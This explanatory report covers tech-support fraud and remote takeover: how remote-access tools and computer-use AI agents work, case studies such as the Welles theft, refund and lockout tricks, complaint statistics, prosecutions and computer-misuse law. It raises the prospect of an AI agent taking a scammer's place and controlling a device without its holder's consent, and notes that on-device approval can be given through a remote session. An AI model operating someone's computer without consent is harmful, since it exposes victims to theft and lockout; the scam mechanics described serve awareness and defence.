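# Remote takeover in tech-support fraud and what it implies for AI agents that operate computers

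## What is remote takeover of a computer, and what is a computer-use agent?

Remote-access software lets someone see and control a computer or phone from elsewhere. Company help desks use it to repair employees' machines, and many people use it to reach an office computer from home or fix a relative's printer. Remote takeover is the abuse of this access, in which an outsider gains control against the wishes or without the knowledge of the device holder, the person whose computer or phone it is. Legitimate remote-access software is enough to do this. In tech-support fraud, a criminal poses as technical or customer support to obtain money, data or control of a device. In *Dial One for Scam* (2016), researchers let such scammers connect to test machines, and the scammers used legitimate products every time.

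The controller is the person or program that decides what happens on the device. In classic tech-support fraud, the controller is a person on the telephone. A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands, so it could in principle take that person's place.

### The parts of a remote connection

A typical connection uses a program on the controlled device, a matching program on the controller's computer, and a server between them that the software's vendor runs. Quick Assist, Microsoft's support tool for Windows, works this way. According to Microsoft's *Use Quick Assist to help users*, both people start the program, and the helper's copy gets a time-limited code from a Microsoft service. The other person types in the code, which the service uses to connect the two copies. A relay server then sends images of the controlled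 screen to the helper and sends the helper's mouse movements and keystrokes back.

Quick Assist uses a relay because home routers and office firewalls generally block connections that arrive from outside but allow those that start from inside. Both copies of Quick Assist connect out to Microsoft's servers over the encrypted protocol that web browsers use, so nobody has to reconfigure a router. Microsoft carries the session but cannot watch it. The company records when the session began and ended, which features were used and any errors, and it keeps data about the two people for no more than three days. Quick Assist writes no log on either computer, so the device holder has no Quick Assist record of what the helper did.

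The streams are simple. *The Remote Framebuffer Protocol* (Richardson and Levine, 2011) sets out the rules followed by VNC, a long-established family of remote-desktop programs. The picture stream is built on one operation, which puts a rectangle of pixels at a given position on the screen. The controller's program requests an update, and the controlled device sends back the rectangles that have changed. On a slow connection, the requests come less often and the controller misses some intermediate states, which does no harm. The input stream consists mainly of short messages reporting that a key went down or up, or that the pointer moved or clicked. Because the protocol treats the screen as pixels, it works with any operating system and any application. A controller can generally do anything that a person sitting at the machine could do with its screen, mouse and keyboard.

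The controller's program stores nothing about the session, so a controller can disconnect, reconnect from another computer, and find the screen as it was. The input also doesn't have to come from a keyboard or mouse. A key message identifies the key but not what pressed it, and Richardson and Levine give the example of handwriting-recognition software that turns pen strokes into key presses.

### Attended sessions and unattended access

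Microsoft's *Solve PC problems remotely using Quick Assist* presents the tool as a way for family and friends to help one another, and warns people to use it only with someone they trust. Suppose a father's printer stops working and he phones his daughter, who looks after his laptop from another city. She reads him a code, which he types into Quick Assist. A dialog appears and he agrees to share his screen. She can now see the screen but can't control the laptop. To move the pointer, she has to request control, which he can allow or deny in a second dialog.

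This is an attended session, a remote connection that a person at the controlled device approves each time. The father can watch everything his daughter does and disconnect at any time. But Quick Assist shows him only the helper's first name and last initial, so his main evidence that the helper is his daughter is her voice on the telephone.

After a few months they tire of this. The laptop needs updates, but the father dislikes the codes and the daughter is free only late in the evening. On her next visit she installs a different product and sets up unattended access, a standing permission to connect without approval from anyone at the device. The program now starts with the laptop and runs in the background so that she can connect. At eleven one night she connects, installs the updates and disconnects while her father is asleep.

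With Quick Assist, the father agreed to each visit and again to each handover of the mouse. Now he has agreed once to every later connection made with the right credentials. If he forgets about the arrangement or changes his mind, the program keeps accepting connections until someone removes it or withdraws the permission. It will also let in a stranger who has the daughter's password. If a stranger had set up the program instead, the father's one agreement would have given the stranger the same access.

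Businesses rely on unattended access through remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, which is remote-access software that IT staff install permanently to look after many machines. Outside contractors called managed service providers run it for their clients. About 90% of small and medium-sized US businesses depend on such providers, according to a 2022 report cited in the *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the plan with other agencies and private companies through a partnership called the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC).

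The plan defines a "remote administration solution" as one that gives a "remote entity" access to a device's applications and network, and that can also grant "unattended, possibly transparent" administrative control. "Transparent" here almost certainly means that the control can operate without the user noticing it. In the same plan, CISA defines RMM software as software that continuously monitors a machine's health and also allows unattended changes to its security configuration, installed applications and local accounts.

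Each item on that list has an innocent use on the father's laptop. The daughter might update the antivirus program, remove a browser add-on that fills his screen with advertisements, or reset a password he has forgotten. A hostile controller could use the same three powers to weaken the machine's defences, add more software and change who can sign in. Changing who can sign in makes lockout possible, which means denying people the use of their own device or account, often to extract payment. Functions like these are called dual-use because they serve both lawful and criminal purposes. CISA's wording also refers to a "remote entity" and doesn't require that entity to be human.

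### What a controller can change

An operating system checks actions against the privileges of the account that performs them, so controlling the mouse does not by itself give someone control of the whole computer. With a standard account, a person can run programs, open personal files and adjust personal settings. With an administrator account, they can also install software for all users, change the computer's main security settings, and create or delete other accounts. When a program attempts one of these administrator-level changes, Windows displays a prompt called User Account Control and allows the change only if someone with the necessary rights approves it.

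In an attended session, the controller mostly has the same permissions as the person who let them in. Microsoft states that a Quick Assist helper has the same permissions on the device as the person sharing it, except that in some situations the sharer has to answer the User Account Control prompts. The type of account the father uses therefore matters. Windows makes the first account on a new computer an administrator, and in a household with one laptop and one user, that is often the only account. If the daughter had given him a standard account and kept the administrator password herself, he could not approve actions that require that password, however persuasive the stranger controlling his session was.

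Products for businesses divide these powers more finely. MSEndpointMgr's *Intune Remote Help* (2026), a guide for IT administrators, describes how Remote Help, the tool Microsoft sells to organisations, has separate modes for different degrees of control. In one mode the helper only sees the screen, and the guide recommends this as the default because it intrudes least on privacy. The helper gets full control only if the person sharing the device explicitly accepts. A further mode, elevation, also lets the helper respond to the administrator prompts. RMM software normally allows still more control, because its component on the device has high privileges of its own, whoever is signed in.

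Privileges protect the computer much better than they protect its owner. The father's email is open in his browser, his photographs are in his own folder, and his bank's website may still have him signed in. Reading or sending a message doesn't change the computer's configuration, so no administrator prompt appears. A controller with only a standard account could still do a great deal in his name.

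### The loop inside a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent combines an AI model with an ordinary program, which developers call a harness. The model receives pictures and text and returns a description of what to do next. It cannot press anything itself, so the harness carries out the action. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

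In the example of the father's printer, an agent could take the daughter's place. The harness sends the model a screenshot and the task of getting the printer working. The model returns one or more actions, such as a click on the settings icon. The harness performs them in order and sends back a new screenshot. If the settings window has opened, the next action might be a click on the list of printers. If an update notice has popped up over the window, the model can detect it in the new screenshot and return a click that closes it. This cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions.

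OpenAI described essentially the same cycle in January 2025, when such systems were new. OpenAI's *Computer using agent* divides it into perception, reasoning and action. The model works from raw pixels with a virtual mouse and keyboard, so it doesn't need a special connection to each application. Anthropic's Claude models operate a desktop on the same principle. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 operations that the model can request, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming in on part of the screen. An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Computer use*, describes the software around the model: a virtual display, a Linux desktop with a browser and office programs, code that translates a request such as "move mouse" into a real movement, and a program that sends the model's actions to the desktop and returns screenshots to the model.

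Like the daughter, the agent needs a view of the screen and a way to send input, the two streams that a remote connection carries. It does not need smooth video, because a new still picture after each action is enough. VNC's protocol already sends pictures on request and accepts key presses generated by software, so a program could take the controller's place without any change to the connection.

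The agent controls whichever machine the harness sends its actions to. Anthropic leaves that choice to the developer, whose application runs every action in an environment the developer controls. This is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps mistakes away from anything valuable. If a harness instead sent its clicks through a remote session, the agent would operate somebody's laptop, with whatever privileges the session had. The basic loop in OpenAI's guide has no step where a person at the screen gives approval, so a developer who wants one has to add it. Judging how reliably current models complete long tasks on an unfamiliar computer requires tests of their abilities, because the design of the loop doesn't show this.

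### How common these agents are in late 2026

Computer-use agents began as tools for developers and have since become consumer products. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, a set of always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each Dot has its own cloud computer, which the owner can open at any time to see what the agent is doing. A Dot can reach more than 4,000 applications through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, can work directly on its owner's laptop. Depending on the accounts its owner has connected, it can also browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for an instruction each time. At first, individual customers needed a $100-a-month subscription. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December OpenAI extended the service to subscribers paying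 $20 and opened it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

Its main rival, Meta's Muse, came out in the United States on 8 September. Muse also runs on a dedicated cloud computer, and Riley notes that most of its uses are free. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half of the launch. Both products can have access to their owners' emails, logins and calendars, according to Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026).

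These figures show how many people have access to an agent, but they are much weaker evidence of how many let one operate their own computer. Agents do much of their work on the cloud machine or through plugins, and someone who opened an account in September may not have used it since. Still, letting an agent operate a personal computer is now an ordinary option in a mass-market product.

A Dot gets that access in a way that resembles the daughter's arrangement. In *OpenAI's Dots*, an early hands-on review, Voorhees (2026) found that the agent could not access the files or applications on a Mac until the owner granted permission from that Mac, and that the ChatGPT application had to be open there too. Voorhees found the rule awkward because some of the Macs were at home while the reviewer was working elsewhere. The workaround was to connect to the distant Mac with remote-access software and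 grant permission through that connection.

For an owner this is a small inconvenience with a sensible solution. It also shows that requiring approval to come from the device itself ensures only that whoever approves controls its mouse and keyboard, and that person may be a remote controller. Microsoft's exception for some administrator prompts narrows this gap for one class of decisions but leaves it open for many others.

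Voorhees owned the computers, chose the agent and gave it permission. The father also knew who was connecting to his laptop and why. In tech-support fraud, strangers trick victims into giving them the same kind of access. So far, people have usually pictured the stranger as a human who must spend time on each victim. What happens if a program controls the device instead, and the person who holds the device never agreed?

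## How does a tech-support scam lead to lasting control and lockout?

In tech-support fraud, a criminal usually gets the victim on the telephone, describes a fault, has the victim install remote-access software, and then takes money through the victim's own accounts. Some criminals come back later, and some lock the device. David Welles, an 87-year-old retired lawyer in New York, went through most of this in 2025. The Star's *Tech support scammers stole US$85,000 from him* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, follows his case through text messages, bank emails and other records.

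### From a search result to an $85,000 transfer

Welles had struggled for hours to get email working on a new iPad, so he tried to call Microsoft's support line on a number he found through Google. The criminal who answered called himself Alex, built a rapport with Welles and assured him that he could fix the problem. Welles had no obvious reason to be suspicious because he had made the call himself. Taking the number from Microsoft's own website would have prevented the scam.

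A more familiar scam begins with a pop-up. Ars Technica's *Your tech support company runs scams. Stop—or disguise with more fraud?* (2026) describes how this worked at Tech Live Connect, a company with a call centre in India. The pop-up warned of a virus, ran a fake scan that always found a problem, and gave a toll-free number. The person who answered often posed as an Apple or Microsoft employee, asked for remote access, diagnosed nonexistent faults and charged hundreds of dollars to fix them. Other scammers call the victim first. Scamwatch, an Australian government service, describes callers who claim to be from a well-known bank, phone company or internet provider. In both cases, the false diagnosis gives the victim a reason to let a stranger into the computer, though Alex hardly needed a false diagnosis because Welles's email really wasn't working.

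Welles then downloaded remote-access software on both his laptop and his iPhone. He could still have refused at this point without losing anything. IDCARE, an Australian and New Zealand support service for victims of identity crime, says in *What is a remote access scam?* that legitimate help is pre-arranged and comes after the customer has contacted the provider. Alex would have seemed to meet the second condition, because Welles believed he had contacted the provider. Someone who has looked up a number therefore needs one more check, such as hanging up and calling the number on the company's own site.

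At some point the laptop's screen went blank, except for what Welles remembered as "little lights flashing around". Welles kept his username and passwords on the hard drive, where Alex could reach them. At 4.45 pm Alex wired $85,000 out of Welles's Citibank account while Welles, unaware, kept talking. The calls lasted nearly five hours in all. A screen that goes blank during a support call is a good reason to cut the internet connection or switch the machine off, and then to ring the bank on a different phone. Welles would have needed a different phone because Alex had software on the iPhone too.

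Citi required a debit card and PIN to add a new recipient, and a one-time password sent by text message to confirm the wire. The scammers seem to have got through both checks. They may have used the software on the iPhone to read the password, since that takes only a view of the screen. The bank received an order from its customer's own device, with the customer's own credentials. "From the bank side, almost everything looks legit," said David Maimon, a criminal justice professor at Georgia State University who also works for a fraud-prevention company. Maimon's analysis of US Treasury data found 16,556 reports of account takeovers in May 2025, compared with 5,145 at the beginning of 2020.

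A little after seven, Welles called his work assistant and mentioned that he had been on the phone with Microsoft all day. She sensed at once that something was wrong. Together they called Alex and then, at around eight, the real Citi, which promised to freeze the accounts but did not mention the wire. Welles checked his balance and saw about $20,000. This didn't alarm him because he had forgotten that he had moved a large sum a few days earlier to pay a tax bill. The next morning a man called to ask whether he had made an $85,000 wire, and told him he didn't need to call the bank. The caller ID showed Citi's private bank, but the man was one of the criminals. By the time Welles reached the real bank and it tried to recall the money, the money had passed through a Wells Fargo account and left.

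Bank staff can sometimes catch a scam that the victim and the software miss. In *‘Only later did I realise how stupid I was’*, Chua (2026) reported on an 85-year-old retiree in Singapore who almost lost 110,000 Singapore dollars to a tech-support scam involving fake police. OCBC staff reported the case to the bank's anti-fraud team, and the bank froze the account and alerted the police.

Acting quickly still matters after the money has left, because the US Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) can ask banks to freeze stolen funds. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the centre made such requests in 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. Among victims aged 60 and over, it froze about half of $65 million, and more than half of those incidents were tech-support or account-takeover scams. These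 rates are a poor guide to the average victim's chances, because most complaints never lead to a freeze request.

Nine days after the theft, Citi refused to reimburse Welles, saying the wire order had used his credentials and registered device. Under the rules that have usually governed such wires, a bank owes no refund if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure and accepted the order in good faith. New York's attorney general has argued in a lawsuit against Citi that wires ordered online should have the same protection as other electronic payments, for which a customer who reports the fraud within 60 days generally bears no more than $500. Banks reply that the statute protecting those payments excludes wires.

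### The refund variant

The FBI's *Scammers Using Computer-Technical Support Impersonation Scams to Target Victims* (2022) describes a version of the scam that does not depend on a computer fault. The victim gets an email about a subscription they never ordered, perhaps a computer protection plan, that will renew within about a day for $300 to $500, and calls the number in the email to cancel.

The scammer who answers agrees to a refund and says that paying it requires remote access to the victim's computer. Some scammers offer a larger refund than the victim asked for. Some run a small program that looks like a service screen, displays fields for the victim's name, bank and refund amount, and then pauses as if processing the request. The scammer then asks the victim to log in to the bank and check that the refund has arrived, which exposes the login details and opens the account on a screen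 they can both control.

The scammer may then black out the screen or lock the victim out of the computer, and wire the money directly. Or the scammer may claim to have refunded far too much by mistake and ask the victim to send back the difference.

The second way depends on a balance that seems to have gone up. The FBI's *Tech Support Scam*, an older notice, explains that the "refund" can come from another of the victim's own accounts. Suppose a woman expects $400. While she isn't looking, the scammer moves $5,000 from her savings to her current account, where she sees it arrive. She wires the extra $4,600 "back", believing this is the honest thing to do. No refund ever existed, so she has lost $4,600. The FBI found that scammers can repeat the trick several times on the same person. Checking all of the victim's accounts, not only the one with the surprising balance, would expose it.

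The refund trick can also follow an ordinary tech-support sale. *Senior falls prey to antivirus scam*, from Canada's banking and investment ombudsman (OBSI), describes a Mr R whose computer froze in 2017 and displayed a virus warning with a phone number. He called and paid $400 for antivirus software, and the refund trick came afterwards. OBSI's lesson from the case is that consumers bear losses from their own actions even when they are innocent victims. A customer who sends the money personally may therefore be in a weaker position than Welles, who could at least show that someone else had ordered the transfer.

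This variant is easiest to stop at the email. A real charge appears on a card or bank statement, and the FBI advises people to contact their bank or card company about an unexpected charge before contacting anyone else. It also advises against doing any banking while someone has remote access to the computer.

### Coming back after the call

Weeks after the theft, another man called Welles, said he was a senior investigator at Citi and promised that Welles would have his money back in a week or so. Welles's bankers confirmed that the caller was from the same group. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Sophisticated Tech Support Scam* describes a woman who gave a caller remote access after seeing a pop-up. He copied her banking information while she watched him pretend to clean out infected files. Days later he called again, this time about the antivirus software he had installed.

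Both of those returns came by telephone, but a criminal can also return through the remote-access software, as the daughter did when she updated her father's laptop at night. A columnist for the Shepparton News, an Australian paper, reported on a reader whose remote connection stayed active after she thought the call was over. Soon afterwards, someone rang her claiming to be from her bank's fraud department. The columnist suspects that the scammers had searched her computer in between to find out where she banked. That is a guess, but it fits the order of events and would explain how the second caller knew her bank.

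The most explicit allegations come from supportaholic.tech, an anonymous website about one scam operation. It alleges that the operation stored remote connections on a central server and used them to re-enter victims' machines without their knowledge, buy gift cards and move money through payment accounts. It also alleges that the scammers left files with fake warnings so that victims would call again. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and the anonymous accuser may have a grudge.

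There is good evidence that scammers return to the same people, but much weaker evidence about how often they do it silently through a household's computer. Unattended access makes silent returns possible, and a victim who finds money missing a month later may never connect it with the call. Anyone who has given a stranger remote access should assume that hanging up did not end it. The safe course is to take the device offline, have someone trustworthy remove the software, and change passwords from a different device. IDCARE cautions that remote-access software on a computer doesn't prove fraud, because an employer or school may have installed it.

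### Four kinds of lockout

People use "locked" for several quite different conditions, and the right response depends on which one they are facing.

| Type | What the device holder loses | What happens to the files | Usual way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page that imitates a lock | The browser window | Nothing | Force the browser to close, or restart |
| Password on the operating system | The ability to start the computer or sign in | They stay on the drive | Reset the password, restore a backup, or copy the files off the drive |
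| Blanked screen during a session | Sight of what the controller is doing | The controller may open or copy them | Cut the internet connection or the power |
| Remote lock through a stolen account | Use of the device, wherever it is | They stay on the device, though the intruder may be able to erase it | Recover the account, then release the lock |
| Ransomware that encrypts files, for comparison | The contents of the files | The software scrambles them | A clean backup or the decryption key |

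The imitation lock is a page that fills the screen, may sound an alarm, and shows a telephone number. When it appears, no stranger has access to the computer and nothing on it has changed. The takeover starts only if the victim calls the number. Mr R's frozen computer may have been showing an imitation lock, although OBSI's account leaves this unclear.

Scammers can truly lock an owner out of a computer by setting a password on the operating system, and the best-known example used a tool that came with Windows. Windows encrypts some sensitive system data, including the stored forms of users' passwords, with an internal key known as Syskey. A utility of the same name, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 2000, could protect that key with an extra password that had to be entered before Windows would start. Scammers who had control of a machine set their own password, which locked the owner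 out at the next restart.

According to Microsoft's *Syskey.exe utility is no longer supported in Windows 10*, the Syskey lock protected only limited data and did not cover all the files on the drive, so a technician could often have copied a victim's documents and photographs using another computer. Getting the same installation of Windows to run again was harder. Elcomsoft's *How to Reset or Recover Windows SYSKEY Passwords* explains that reinstalling or repairing Windows did not solve the problem unless the user had a recent backup or restore point. Elcomsoft sells password-recovery software and so has an interest in making the lock seem serious, but it concedes that the protection was never secure and that victims can now recover or reset the password.

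Microsoft removed Syskey from Windows 10 in version 1709, released in October 2017. Elcomsoft attributes the decision to the lockouts. Microsoft's main reasons were that Syskey's cryptography had become easy to break and that the tool protected only limited data, though it also mentioned that hackers had used Syskey in ransomware scams. Microsoft therefore had grounds to remove it even without the scams.

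Computers that had not yet been upgraded to Windows 10 version 1709 remained exposed. In a thread on Microsoft's support forum, *win 10 version 1709 external syskey* (2017), one user reported an attack on 26 November 2017, about a month after that version appeared. The user paid for a key and got back in, but did not save the key. The user then could not install version 1709, which would have removed Syskey, because the upgrade does not work on a system that still has an external Syskey password. G5 Cyber Security's *Lock My PC Used By Tech Support Scammers, Dev Offers Free Recovery* reported that scammers were also using a free screen-locking program to demand "support" fees, and that its developer offered victims free recovery.

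Scammers usually blank the screen to hide what they are doing, and it stays blank only until the session ends. Welles saw his laptop go blank, and in the FBI's 2022 notice the screen goes black during the wire transfers. Switching off the computer restores the screen and interrupts the scammer's control. But if the remote-access software permits unattended access, it will start again when the computer does, so the computer should stay offline until someone has removed the software.

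A scammer could also lock a victim's device without a remote-access session. Phone and computer makers let owners lock a lost device by signing in to their account on a website, so a scammer who had read the password during a call could do the same days later from anywhere. None of the victims described above reported this, so it is better treated as a risk inferred from how the feature works than as an established practice of tech-support scammers. To recover the account, the victim has to go through the company that runs it, which will ask for proof of ownership. Someone cleaning up after a takeover should therefore secure the email and device accounts early, since they can usually be used to reset the others.

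The FBI's descriptions of lockout and ransomware overlap. It defines ransomware as malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until someone pays, without mentioning encryption. In its older notice on tech-support scams, it described scammers who take control of a device or bank account and won't release it without a ransom. Encryption still matters to the victim, because files on a locked computer may be intact if they haven't been encrypted. It therefore makes sense to have someone check before paying the scammer or wiping the machine.

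### What the complaint figures count

IC3 received 47,794 complaints about tech and customer support fraud in 2025, with losses of $2.13 billion. Only investment fraud and business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into misdirecting payments, cost more. Complaints rose by a third and losses by 46% from 2024, when IC3 recorded 36,002 complaints and $1.46 billion in losses. The average loss per complaint in 2025 was about $44,700, far more than the few hundred dollars charged for a sham repair. Cryptocurrency came up in 36% of the complaints, which accounted for 57% of the losses.

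| Age of complainant | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 405 | $2.3 million | $5,700 |
| 20–29 | 3,045 | $45.7 million | $15,000 |
| 30–39 | 4,864 | $119.3 million | $24,500 |
| 40–49 | 5,182 | $261.3 million | $50,400 |
| 50–59 | 5,512 | $283.5 million | $51,400 |
| 60 and over | 21,333 | $1,040.7 million | $48,800 |
| Not given | 7,453 | $381.8 million | $51,200 |

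The last row and the averages are calculated from the FBI's totals. People aged 60 and over filed 45% of the complaints and bore 49% of the losses. They stand out more for how many complained than for how much each lost, since complainants in their forties and fifties lost slightly more on average. Most of the growth in losses in 2025 came from everyone else, whose losses more than doubled, while losses among people aged 60 and over rose by only 6%, from $982 million. Some of that change may come from older complainants leaving the age question blank, but even if all the losses in the last row belonged to people aged 60 and over, losses among younger people would still have risen.

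These figures are all counts of complaints, and many victims never file one. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026) interviewed almost five dozen victims of various scams for *Scams in the US are at a record high*. Many had been ridiculed by friends and family and treated dismissively by law enforcement, which gives people reason to keep quiet. Smaller problems are that one person can file twice, losses are partly self-reported, and the FBI revises its classifications as investigations proceed.

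Lockouts are hard to count because the FBI gives each complaint exactly one of 26 crime types, and none of them is lockout. If a man gives a fake technician access to his computer, finds it locked with a password the next morning and pays to have the password removed, an analyst could reasonably file his complaint under tech support, extortion or ransomware. The FBI can also label any complaint as involving cryptocurrency, AI or crimes against children, but it has no label for lockout or remote-access software. Its 3,611 ransomware complaints aren't a usable count of lockouts either, since they include attacks on hospitals and factories and probably leave out most scammers' locks.

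Australia's Scamwatch reports remote access scams separately and put losses from them at 15.5 million Australian dollars in 2023, but it gives no figure for lockouts either. How many tech-support victims lose the use of their device, and for how long, remains unknown.

### The companies behind the calls

A scam that takes hours of conversation needs staff, telephone numbers and a way to accept payment. Tech Live Connect, a Singapore-based company with an Indian call centre, put a lot of work into accepting payments. Michael Cotter, an American, owned and ran it. Customers paid by card, and many later disputed the charge. A payment that a bank reverses after such a dispute is called a chargeback. Banks that handle card payments typically drop a merchant whose chargebacks exceed 1% to 3% of its sales, because a high rate suggests fraud.

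From 2016 banks began to restrict the company because of its high chargeback rate. Cotter and others lowered the rate by adding sham sales. According to the Justice Department's *Information* (2026), the document that set out the charge, they bought prepaid virtual cards and used them to make thousands of small payments to their own company. A merchant with 1,000 sales and 50 chargebacks, for example, has a rate of 5%. Adding 4,000 sham sales lowers the rate to 1%, although just as many customers have been cheated. In March 2018 one of Cotter's associates ordered about 500 cards, each loaded with $13.95, to fund roughly 3,000 transactions. The group entered real customers' personal details to make the payments look genuine, and showed the improved figures to other banks to open new accounts.

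The scheme ran until about July 2020 and involved more than $2.4 million in payments to outside vendors. Consumers lost about $8 million. This spending suggests that access to card payments was worth a great deal to the company. Under the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2026), Cotter pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $600,000. The department's *Rhode Island Man Sentenced for Years-Long Bank Fraud Conspiracy* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him to 28 months in prison in April 2026. The charge concerned what he told the banks, but the same documents also describe the fraud on consumers.

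Other businesses supplied the calls. The Justice Department's *two business executives plead guilty tech support fraud scheme* reports that the former heads of a US telecommunications company admitted selling phone numbers, call routing and call tracking to customers they knew were running tech-support scams. The department's *three sentenced international multi million dollar tech support fraud scheme* (2026) describes a platform that routed about 15 million calls from pop-ups to call centres for a fee per call. Its operator made about $2 million, and prosecutors tied about $19 million of losses to him, or a little over a dollar per call. Unless the loss figure is far too low, the vast majority of callers paid nothing, and the call centres must have spent much of their time on people who hung up or refused.

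Police have raided call centres that run these scams. The FBI counted about 175 arrests in 2025 from 13 joint operations with Indian authorities. That December, a raid in Noida, near Delhi, led to six arrests over a network that had defrauded more than 600 Americans, with reported losses of over $48.7 million.

### From households to company networks

In February 2026 the security company Huntress found the same approach in use against five organisations it helps to protect. Huntress' *Exorcising Demons* describes how the attackers first flooded selected employees with spam, then rang them, in one case on a personal mobile phone, posing as their employer's IT support and offering to stop it. The employees had a real problem, which the attackers had created, and the call seemed to come from the people who would normally fix it. A company can stop the scam at this point by having staff hang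 up and ring the help desk on its usual internal number.

Employees who believed the caller approved a Quick Assist session or installed another remote-access program. Quick Assist's consent prompts offered little protection because the employees thought they were accepting help from their own IT department. While the employee watched, the attacker opened a website made to look like a Microsoft anti-spam control panel. The site prompted the employee for their email address and password, displayed fake progress messages, and supplied a "patch" that was malware. Like the fake virus scan and the fake refund screen, the fake panel gave the victim something plausible to look at.

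The malware was a modified version of Havoc, a publicly available toolkit for controlling computers after a break-in. It let the attackers continue without the employee's help. In one organisation they moved from the first computer to nine more within eleven hours. Huntress inferred from this speed that they intended to steal data, hold systems to ransom, or both. It observed neither outcome, so the inference depends on similar attacks elsewhere. The methods closely resembled those of Black Basta, a ransomware group that reportedly went dormant in late 2025. Former members may have kept using these methods, or rivals may have copied them.

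The attackers also installed legitimate RMM software on some machines as a backup, which could keep them connected even if defenders found and removed the malware. This is the clearest documented case in this report of scammers arranging their own way back in. Huntress warns that investigators can miss such plain activity while they concentrate on the sophisticated code. A household victim needs someone to remove one unfamiliar program, but a company may already have the same kind of program on every computer and has to work out which copies its own IT staff installed.

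## Why does legitimate software have the same powers, and where does the law draw the line?

Businesses buy RMM programs for the same functions that intruders want, so an intruder's copy may look no different from the one a company's own IT staff installed. Courts and regulators therefore have to consider who agreed to the access and what the people who sold or used the tool knew and intended.

### What each power is for

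Unattended access exists because many computers need work when nobody is sitting at them. If a database in a data centre stops at three in the morning, a technician has to get in without waiting for someone to click "allow". Office computers need it too, because an update may force a restart. A clinic can't accept that with patients in the waiting room, so its IT contractor does the work overnight.

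A hidden screen protects privacy when the controller is the rightful user. When a payroll clerk connects to her office computer from home, blanking the office monitor keeps her colleagues from reading everyone's salary as she works. But the person controlling David Welles's laptop blanked the screen while he was sitting in front of it, to keep him from seeing what they were doing.

Remote locking lets the owner of a laptop left on a train stop a thief from using it. A company can do the same when a former employee keeps a machine that holds customer records. In lawful use, whoever orders the lock has a better claim to the device than the person holding it.

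Silent installation, which puts a program on a computer without showing its user any prompts, makes sense when an organization manages many computers. A firm with 5,000 laptops may need to close a security hole in a day. If it asked every employee to approve the fix and 2% ignored the request, 100 laptops would remain open to attack. The firm owns the laptops and can tell employees once, when they join, that it manages them.

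In each of these cases, someone with the right to decide agreed beforehand, but that person is often not the one holding the device. The firm's employees never approve the individual installations, and the thief doesn't approve the lock. A rule that required the consent of whoever is at the keyboard would outlaw much ordinary IT work.

### Why criminals choose legitimate products

In June 2023, CISA and its partners, including the FBI, released the *Guide to Securing Remote Access Software*, which covers both the legitimate use and abuse of these products (CISA, 2023). Several of the reasons it gives for the abuse involve trust that the vendor has already earned.

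With code signing, for example, a software company signs its program with a secret digital key, and an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to that company. Windows can then check that the file came from the company and that nobody has altered it since. A genuine copy passes this check even if a criminal had the victim download it, because the signature identifies the program's publisher, not who will control it. Antivirus companies have a similar difficulty, since treating a popular support tool as malware would break it for every paying customer.

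Remote-access traffic also looks normal. These products generally connect to their vendor's servers over an encrypted channel, as Quick Assist does. If a firm's help desk already uses the product, an intruder's session appears in network records as another connection to an address that staff contact every day. The US National Security Agency, which helped write the guide, warned in its own announcement that attackers use such software to "blend in with regular network activities" (NSA, 2023). Encryption also makes it harder for a firewall to inspect files sent through the session.

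Commercial products also save criminals the work of writing and maintaining a remote access trojan, a malicious program that gives an outsider control of a computer. They do much the same job, and their vendors fix the bugs. Some run from a single downloaded file, which can get around a company's restrictions on installing software. RMM software lets an intruder control many victims' machines from one console.

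CISA and its partners wrote for organisations, and their recommended controls, such as allowing only approved products, assume an IT department. The reasons probably rank differently in a household, where nobody reads network records. It must help a caller like Welles's "Alex" a great deal that the victim can download a working program from a real company's website.

### Access "without authorization"

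The main American statute on computer intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which protects nearly every computer connected to the internet. The Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information by doing so. Congress defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter, but did not define "without authorization".

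The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login and the records were open to him, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down" test, what matters is whether a person may enter a computer, or a particular area within it, regardless of motive.

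If the daughter who updates her father's laptop at night reads his email out of curiosity, she is using access that he gave her for another purpose. A court might conclude that the gate was up because nothing on the laptop kept her out of his mailbox. It might also conclude that the gate to the mailbox was down because he had given her access to the laptop for repairs but not to his email. The majority in *Van Buren* expressly declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies count too.

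Lockout comes under a different part of the Act, which makes it an offence to knowingly send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the availability of a system or its data. A startup password that shuts the owner out fits that definition even if every file is intact. A scammer who had permission to connect still had no permission to lock the machine, so the owner's original consent would be a weak defence. Demanding money to undo the damage can be a further offence.

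In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers similar conduct. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. This applies whether the person clicks or has a program do the clicking. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access "of the kind in question" and no consent to it from anyone who has that right.

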